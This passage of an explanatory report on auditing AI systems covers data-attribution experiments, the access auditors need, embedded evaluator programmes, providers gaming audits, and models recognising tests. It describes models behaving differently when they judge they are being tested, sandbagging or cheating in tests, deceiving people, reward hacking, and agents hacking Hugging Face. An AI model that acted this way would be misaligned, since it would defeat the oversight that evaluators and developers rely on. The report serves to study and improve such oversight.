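A control experiment showed that most of the methods could work. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples that it scored highest:

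| Method of removal | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC's advantage over random removal could easily be due to chance, because the gap of 1.8 percentage points is only about as large as the expected random error with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Some examples matter more than others, so counting the bad examples a method finds can't replace retraining the model without them.

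The control was much easier than the main experiment because half its data was bad advice that any reader could recognise. The control rules out a general fault in the judge and the probe, but it doesn't show that they could find a few influential examples among 25,000 ordinary ones.

### Two explanations for the failure

Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why filtering failed. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread across nearly all the examples. Or the model may have already learned several assistant-like personas, each with its own habits, and fine-tuning merely brought them out. Before SFT, Olmo 3 had been through a stage called mid-training on 100 billion tokens, which included instructions, worked reasoning and the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3.

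The researchers trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on science and reasoning problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared. Since a model can learn to present both sides of an issue by training on coding problems, it probably did not learn the habit from any particular conversation about politics. The result fits either explanation, because the coding answers might also contain weak traces of the habit.

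Other tests support the persona explanation. Before SFT, the model often strayed from the question and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers began its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its behaviour was closer to the fine-tuned model's. The difference disappeared for some behaviours but remained clear for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, which were also less common after training on code. When the researchers trained a model from before the mid-training stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

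Refusal differed from the other behaviors in every test. Training on code or reasoning alone did not increase it, removing the flagged examples reduced it, and adding them to the coding data brought it back. Validating feelings is harder to explain. One test suggested that the model had learned it during SFT, but filtering had no effect, so the persona explanation can't account for everything.

Rosser and Lee's experiment only approximated real fine-tuning. They used just 1% of Olmo 3's SFT data and trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The resulting model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3. Full training on all the data might teach more of these behaviours instead of just bringing them out, in which case the attribution methods would have more influence from the data to detect.

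The Olmo 2 result is compatible with the Olmo 3 result. In Olmo 2, DPO had created the harmful compliance, which the earlier checkpoint didn't show on the same prompts, and some of the DPO examples clearly rewarded it. Most of the behaviours in the Olmo 3 study were things any chatbot does.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Removing some examples may also be too weak a test of their influence. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four open models, looking for examples that affected whether a model admits that a question can't be answered. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had little consistent effect, and sometimes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Rewriting their answers to encourage or discourage such admissions had a large effect, much larger than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

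They found the same pattern when they tested whether Olmo 2 refused harmful requests. The model's score on one benchmark, HarmBench, was 84.1%, where higher is safer. They then changed the examples that EK-FAC rated as most helpful to refusal, or an equal number of random ones:

| | Examples EK-FAC rated most helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 41.6% | 63.1% |

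Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when deleting the training examples has little effect, which is useful to developers who want to repair a model. For attribution, the deletion result matters more because it shows what the original examples contributed. Rewriting the examples introduces a new cause, so a resulting change in the model's behavior doesn't show that the originals caused the failure.

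Deleting data had little effect on refusal here, although it worked for Rosser and Lee, who removed a share four to ten times as large. The examples left after the smaller deletion may have been enough to teach the model the same behavior.

### How often influence functions find the right data

To measure how well an attribution method works, researchers need to know in advance which data taught the model something. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts it could not have learned elsewhere, such as the output of a made-up function. If N documents taught a fact, they counted how many of those documents were among the N that the method ranked highest.

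EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time when each fact had one document, but found only 45% of the right documents when each fact had 50. Another gradient-based method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%, and to almost zero when the data also contained irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the question. A keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names were easy to match.

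Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was usually in a few words of a document, and the methods diluted it by averaging over the whole text. The usual loss function makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then:

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

When a model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth as large as that of the log-odds loss, so the words that state the fact hardly count. Switching to the log-odds loss and keeping only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, changing only the loss improved the results of retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. Older negative results for influence functions may therefore partly reflect how researchers calculated influence.

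In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a similar test of pre-training. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence functions could find the sentences left out of the other model's training data. For patterns like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results were such sentences. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, it was at most 35%.

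Many of the other results were still relevant. For a fact linking Paris and France, two thirds of the top results from the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two. These may well have helped the model guess. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences for well-documented facts, the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it could usually get the same facts right without them. Even a perfect attribution method could not trace such facts to a small set of sentences.

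Reinforcement learning makes tracing harder still, because the model produces its own training data as it learns. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behaviour in a small model during reinforcement learning, then tried to find the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. In two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method designed to look for the behaviour. A method that beats chance may therefore only be finding the steps that changed the model most.

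### When attribution methods disagree

Two methods can trace the same failure to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

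In one test, Schoenegger and Roth checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used text embeddings and the other used shared words. They conclude that a method that needs little compute can't reliably replace a compute-heavy one from another family. They didn't test which methods were right.

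The disagreement can affect who gets blamed. Goodfire ranked the Olmo 2 data in four ways to identify the four worst of the 20 models that had written it, and each ranking produced a different set. An auditor who used only one ranking could have accused the wrong supplier. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the desired claim. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the method in advance and confirming its result by retraining.

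### Which behaviours can be traced

Investigators have had the most success tracing behaviours that the model first learned in the training stage they examined, from a distinctive part of that stage's data. Examples include denying true inventions, complying with harmful requests that include a word limit, and refusing harmful requests. General assistant habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue, do not fit this description. Individual facts and grammatical patterns fall in between, because models can often learn them from indirect evidence.

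Before scoring any data, an investigator can check whether removing examples from a training stage is likely to help. It probably won't if the checkpoint from before that stage already shows the behaviour when prompted to answer like an assistant, or if a copy trained only on coding problems also develops it. A general tendency to flatter users could well be such a case, but a model may also flatter only in specific situations. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a method, which the company is building into a product, for predicting what a model will learn from preference data. Goodfire expected DPO on the data for Olmo models to make a model more sycophantic, but its overall sycophancy hardly changed. The increase was confined to nonsensical questions about physics, which the model began to praise as profound.

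Goodfire also found training examples that taught models to offer web links, almost all of them invented, on sensitive subjects. Its changes to the data and training only partly reduced the invented links and the praise for nonsensical physics. When Goodfire deliberately added mentions of goblins to the data, so that about half of the model's answers mentioned them, it could find the source and remove the effect.

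## What auditors need to see

Goodfire could trace Olmo 2's harmful answers because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the model's training data and checkpoints. Companies with closed models publish neither, so outside auditors have to ask for them and explain why they need them. What they need depends on what they are trying to find out. Auditors have little use for training data when checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but they need it to find which examples taught the chatbot to do so.

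The table shows the minimum information an auditor needs to answer each of six questions. "Yes" marks information the auditor normally needs, and "helps" marks information that speeds up the search or makes the answer more reliable. Configuration history means past system prompts, settings and software versions, with their dates. Training data includes the model's outputs during reinforcement learning, with their reward scores.

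| Question | Queries | Reasoning traces | Traffic logs | Configuration history | Checkpoints | Weights | Training data | Staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the failure occur? | Yes | Helps | Helps | – | – | Helps | – | – |
| How often in real use? | Helps | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Has the served model changed? | Yes | – | – | Helps | – | Helps | – | Helps |
| Is the prompt or the harness responsible? | Yes | Helps | Helps | Yes | – | – | – | Helps |
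| Which reward is responsible? | Yes | Helps | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Helps |
| Which data are responsible? | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Helps | Yes | Helps |

Only traffic logs show how often people write the kind of prompt that fails. To detect a change in the served model, the auditor needs the model's answers from before the change. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside researchers also need lasting access to the old version if they want to repeat a test after an update.

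Finding the cause of a failure requires ablations, so the auditor needs permission to change parts of the system as well as information about it. To test the effect of a reward or a set of training examples, the developer can train two versions of the model to the auditor's design and let the auditor query both, so the auditor doesn't need to hold the weights.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, drew up a similar list in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. For this they would need to:

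- run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- run classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training

For a more thorough investigation, METR adds ablations of the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests doing narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

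Access to all this information doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it in time. OpenAI controlled its own models, logs and training data, yet it took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

### The dispute over depth

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by Cen and Alur, lists the reasons Casper and colleagues gave. An auditor who can only query a system will find it hard to form a general picture of how it behaves, and can't study its components separately. Simple tests can mislead, and methods for explaining a model from its outputs have serious limits. An auditor with only black-box access also can't suggest how to fix a violation they find.

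Cen and Alur are more optimistic. They ask what minimum access an audit needs, given that companies want to protect trade secrets and auditors have limited money and expertise. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and even the random starting weights. An auditor therefore can't be sure how a model behaves from reading its training data, but can test it directly by querying the finished model. They compare querying the model to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting every part. Such a black-box test also keeps working when the company changes its architecture or training methods.

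For these reasons they consider access to the whole training pipeline "often unnecessary". They accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show how to correct a fault, and they recommend adding limited, carefully chosen access to other information. One of their examples is Facebook, whose system for inferring what users liked gave emotional reactions five times the weight of an ordinary "like" and so amplified emotional content. An auditor who had read that part of the training procedure could have asked the company to justify the weighting.

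Later evidence on detection partly supports Cen and Alur. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools found more planted behaviours than the white-box tools did. But those black-box tools wrote the beginning of the model's answer or used the model outside the chat format, and ordinary chatbots don't let users do either. An auditor may gain more from having fewer limits on how they query the model than from access to its weights, but would still need the company's cooperation.

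Black-box tests are much weaker when a rule concerns the worst case. Cen and Alur's framework includes such rules, for example a limit on the most harmful output over a whole set of inputs. Charnock and colleagues argue that sampling can't cover the enormous number of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. White-box access gives the auditor better ways to search, but it doesn't guarantee finding everything.

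Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on attribution. Camargo proves that an auditor can't identify a cause from one service's outputs alone, and investigators who found convincing causes nearly always had inside information. But they often didn't need to examine the weights. OpenAI traced the goblins mainly through reward scores and training outputs, and Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints through software changes and their dates. Both cases fit Cen and Alur's advice to add selected information to black-box tests, provided that the auditor can choose the information.

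The two sides are largely describing different tasks. Cen and Alur mostly discuss whether a system complies with an existing written rule. Casper and colleagues also expect an auditor to understand the system and propose remedies. Cen and Alur agree that broader access makes deeper audits possible, but the two sides still disagree about how much access an auditor should get by default.

The legal burden of proof can affect how much access companies give auditors, as Cen and Alur explain. Suppose a rule allows dangerous advice in at most 1% of conversations, and a company lets an auditor send 100 queries, none of which produces any. A system with a 1% failure rate would get this result about 37% of the time, so it is weak evidence of compliance. If the law presumes compliance, the company passes and has no reason to allow more queries. If the law instead presumes non-compliance and requires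 95% confidence, the company has a reason to allow about 300 queries, because it needs that many without a failure to pass.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) separately objects that outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Auditors couldn't determine that by querying the model or even inspecting its weights.

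### What "appropriate" access could mean

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access. It doesn't explain in practical terms what this involves. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026, and matched them to three standards that the Code mentions:

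| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Queries, reasoning traces, checkpoints, and versions without safety training or filters | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients and the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, safety measures, and statements about internal tests | Also tool configurations and detailed test methods | Also the datasets' contents, the harness design and full internal test reports |
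| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large increase in capability | A release decision that depends on the results |

These levels describe what an evaluator can see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, a separate proposal that grades how much confidence an audit supports.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on the access companies had publicly granted, earlier research and discussions with experts. They think AL2 is already feasible, since developers have at different times let outsiders fine-tune models, see token probabilities and study safety filters. Even AL1 would be an improvement in some respects, because the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and that meeting "best practice"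 or "the state of the art" may not amount to compliance.

The access levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and are less suited to investigating deployed systems. None of them includes traffic logs, past configurations or the reward scores from training. An auditor with AL3 access could examine every weight in ChatGPT and still not know how many users had received flattering answers.

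Charnock and colleagues read the Code's provision for models already in use as requiring companies to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures, together with their reasoning traces. This would allow at least one useful ablation, in which an evaluator sends the same prompts to such a version and to the public one. The evaluator could then find out how much the safety measures reduce a failure, or whether they cause it, as when a filter makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests.

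### Leaks, theft and privacy

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and that a version without safety training could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another.

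Thieves also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole an API key (a password for sending requests to a model) from METR and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could have done far more harm.

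A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to sort these risks by type of access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safety measures
- accidental exposure of information
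- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

They rate the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, including queries, model internals and training data. They then assign technical, procedural and contractual safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. The safeguards follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access a task requires and only for as long as the task takes.

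The taskforce also recommends common names for levels of access, shared standards for providing it, and regular updates as threats change. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from a count of past breaches. Google, which would have to grant such access, supported the project. The study doesn't cover access by government regulators.

Most replies to the security objection involve keeping the model where it is. A developer can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite them to work in its offices. It can also give them accounts that expire, record what they do and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries use such measures routinely. More advanced tools include secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that can hide each party's data from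 the other. Enclaves still require everyone to be online at once, and privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

Users' privacy is a different problem, because the company can't simply agree to give it up on their behalf. For many questions, the auditor doesn't need to read whole logs. The auditor could write a classifier, have the company run it on a random sample of conversations, and receive only the counts. Someone would still have to check the classifier's mistakes. The auditor could estimate the share of correct flags to within about seven percentage points by reading 200 flagged conversations with the personal details removed. The auditor would also have to check a sample of unflagged conversations for missed failures.

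### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way it trains them, according to the commitment quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

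The redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

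People disagree about how far to rely on outside auditors. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" much, so the evidence should be public. Her argument applies less to ordinary failures of deployed models. An outside team could use well-understood methods to confirm that a prompt change caused a drop in quality, even if the company kept the prompt secret.

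OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations taking part:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
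| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In January, Charnock and colleagues said that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box work on a closed model. The Goodfire arrangement seems to include such work.

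NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot that appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. The terms he quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication.

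The attestation rule could matter a great deal for tracing a failure to its cause. Staff may know why a team changed a reward or ignored a warning even when no document records the reason, and an assessor would find this information the hardest to confirm in another way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement.

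Anthropic's arrangement may be the broader of the two for models already in public use, because Amodei's commitment explicitly includes finished models and incidents. METR could use it to investigate a failure in a released Claude model, although its first major assessment under the arrangement was about the pace of research. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", but they may still help explain failures in public products. Transluce's staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A similar review in early 2025 might have revealed that no launch test for GPT-4o measured sycophancy.

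Apollo will also see selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes to training, the kinds of information an investigator would need to trace such a failure to a reward. OpenAI says it will share resources including source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, but it doesn't mention users' conversations with ChatGPT. Without a sample of those conversations, an assessor might be able to explain a failure in ChatGPT but not estimate how many people it had affected.

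## When the provider or the model acts differently under audit

An auditor with good access can still reach the wrong conclusion if the system behaves differently during the audit. Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, calls an audit manipulated if the auditor and ordinary users get different answers to even one input. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers honest configuration mistakes as well as deliberate deception. It also assumes that a system always gives the same answer to the same input. A chatbot's answers can vary, so an auditor would have to compare how often each kind of answer appears in the audit and in ordinary use.

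### Observed cases

One of the clearest cases comes from advertising rather than language models. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams it found. This gave the regulators a false impression of compliance, because Meta had removed only the scams they were likely to see.

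Some other discrepancies have less certain explanations. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation. Researchers found that TikTok's research interface lacked some videos on its website. In 2025, outsiders concluded that Meta had entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' preferences, and released a different version to the public. Meta never conceded this, and Godinot makes no claim about anyone's intent.

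Some unofficial resellers also appear to misdescribe the models they sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 models sold by three of them. Eleven of the models failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers did not contact the resellers during the study, because a warning might have led the resellers to change what they served. They caution that fingerprint results support a claim that a model was substituted but don't prove it.

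None of these cases shows an AI developer giving safety auditors a specially prepared model. Researchers have studied that possibility mainly through mathematics and simulations.

### What queries cannot certify

Suppose an auditor checks whether a lender's model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates. Let d be the gap in approval rates among the applicants in the audit, ε the largest gap allowed, and n the number of applicants in the smaller group. Godinot and colleagues prove that a company that wants to pass by altering answers must change at least this many:

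altered answers ≥ (d − ε) × n

If 400 applicants are split evenly between two groups and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit, the company could pass by changing two answers (0.01 × 200).

Random sampling normally lets an auditor generalise from a few hundred answers to millions, because the same process produces all of them. The auditor can't rely on this if the company is deceptive. Godinot considers a company that must stand by every answer it gave the auditor but can otherwise replace its model afterwards. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the answers the auditor has collected don't limit what the others can be. Before an audit, the gap in approval rates between two groups can be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200 points. After an audit of 10% of each group, the range could still be as wide as 180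 points.

Godinot proves that no strategy for choosing questions beats picking the same number from each group at random. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) discusses an earlier hope that auditors would need fewer queries if the company disclosed its model type. Disclosure can help with simple models, but the advantage disappears as models become more flexible. The proofs concern yes-or-no decisions on a finite list of inputs. A language model has far more possible inputs and answers, so auditing one is unlikely to be easier.

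Therefore, no finite number of queries can prove that users get the same answers as the auditor, or that they will after the audit. Queries can still establish a failure. If a chatbot gives the auditor dangerous medical advice, that is evidence that the system can produce such advice, whatever the company's intentions.

### Knowing something the company doesn't

Auditors can detect some manipulation by comparing a company's answers with those they would expect from an honest one. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls these expectations the auditor's prior. Godinot proves that the prior gives no protection if the company knows it, because the company can then choose answers that both meet the rule and look honest.

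A private set of examples with known answers works better. Godinot simulated companies that tried to hide unfairness in models that classify photographs of celebrities. As the auditor used more photographs, the amount of unfairness a company could hide fell to zero for models that recognised smiles, but not for models that recognised high cheekbones, probably because people disagree about what counts as high. By the same reasoning, a private set would probably help more in an audit of drug doses than in an audit of flattery.

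The auditor can also question the public product without announcing the audit, then include some of the same questions in the official test. If the company alters m of the n answers in that test, and k of the questions are such checks, then:

chance of catching the company = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check. If it never recognises one, 50 checks have a 22% chance of finding at least one altered answer when two out of 400 are altered, and a 99.5% chance when 40 are. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor would need to repeat the questions and compare the results statistically, as in the test for behavioural shift.

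Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which questions count. The company and auditor agree on a large set of questions, and the company commits to an answer for every one. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique, private information retrieval, to look up some of the answers without revealing which. A company that wants to cheat must alter answers across the whole set, which makes it easier to catch. The researchers calculated the chance of catching a company that hides half of the gap between two groups, with 20 checks:

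| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The chance stays tiny for hate speech because the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data and the original gap is under one percentage point, so the company needs to alter very few answers. The company also knows the full set of questions and may behave differently on other questions. For a chatbot, a fixed set would prevent the auditor from following up on an odd answer.

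Another approach has the company run most of the evaluations needed to support a claim about its model. In a protocol from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), an auditor who makes 100 evaluations can verify a claim that the company needs about 10,000 evaluations to support, ignoring constant factors. The claim is about one fixed model, so the auditor still has to find out whether users get that model.

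### Checking which model users get

API-TAIL can test whether a service runs the model it claims to, if that model's weights are public. Mei and colleagues run each answer from the service through their own copy of the claimed model and measure how improbable the text is under it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to raise or lower the improbability of the whole batch of answers, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still stand out.

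When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. When the requests resembled those of ordinary users, it almost never detected one substitute, an earlier Qwen model of the same size served by its developer. A company that secretly kept serving an older model could therefore go undetected.

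*KBF* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect service with the developer's official one, so it doesn't need the model's weights. The method detected all 155 complete substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It could also reach a 95% detection rate when as little as 15% of the traffic went to a substitute.

These methods are useful against dishonest resellers, but much less so if the developer of a closed model is deceiving the auditor, because the auditor has neither the weights nor an independent official service to compare against. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit. Only the highest, AAL-4, is meant to rule out serious deception by the company, and they don't consider it feasible yet.

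A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards caused the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the firm included those answers, so its published score combined the two models' results. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both approaches are defensible, but readers need to know which one produced a score.

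### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently under audit even if its developer is honest. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates this ability from a model's tendency to consider, without prompting, whether it is being tested and to act on the answer.

Researchers asked 12 models to classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

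Asking a model directly is meant to give an upper limit on its awareness of being tested, if it answers honestly. The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. On two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive for the request, but usually did when asked where the conversation came from.

Reading a model's reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. As Google's accidental penalty showed, training can also remove a subject from the written reasoning while the behaviour continues. Developers therefore look for signs of awareness in a model's activations too. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's activations suggested that it privately considered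 whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It also mentioned testing about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did, mainly because it refused more requests and worded its refusals differently.

Anthropic also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5, which did not always state that awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated it significantly more than earlier models did. These results can't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' scores, which measure how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often they think about tests while working.

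### Why recognition can bias a result either way

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better because it expects someone to judge its behaviour. It may also behave worse, because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do badly, or use its knowledge that it is in a test to cheat. If r is the share of tests that the model recognises, then:

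measured failure rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model fails in 5% of real conversations and in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 30% of tests and never fails in those, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 3.5%. If it instead fails in 15% of the tests it recognises, the auditor will measure 8%.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with this awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. But the effect may be small in a particular test. Kissane and colleagues, for instance, saw no significant change in cheating when they made their coding audits more realistic. An auditor who finds that a model recognised a test should therefore treat the result as uncertain,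 but can't assume the model was hiding something.

Auditors can make tests more realistic by building them from real traffic. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. This preserves a real user's request, but the earlier answers come from another model. Li and colleagues found that the original model still affected how much a conversation seemed like a test, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. Outside auditors also rarely have access to real traffic. Parts of an agent's test must remain simulated because the agent can't safely repeat a real purchase or resend a real email.

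A company can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in live use. If the model flatters users in 2% of test conversations and 6% of similar live ones, the tests understate how often it flatters users. The cause could be evaluation awareness or a difference between the test requests and what people really ask. When failures are rare, false alarms make the live rate hard to measure.

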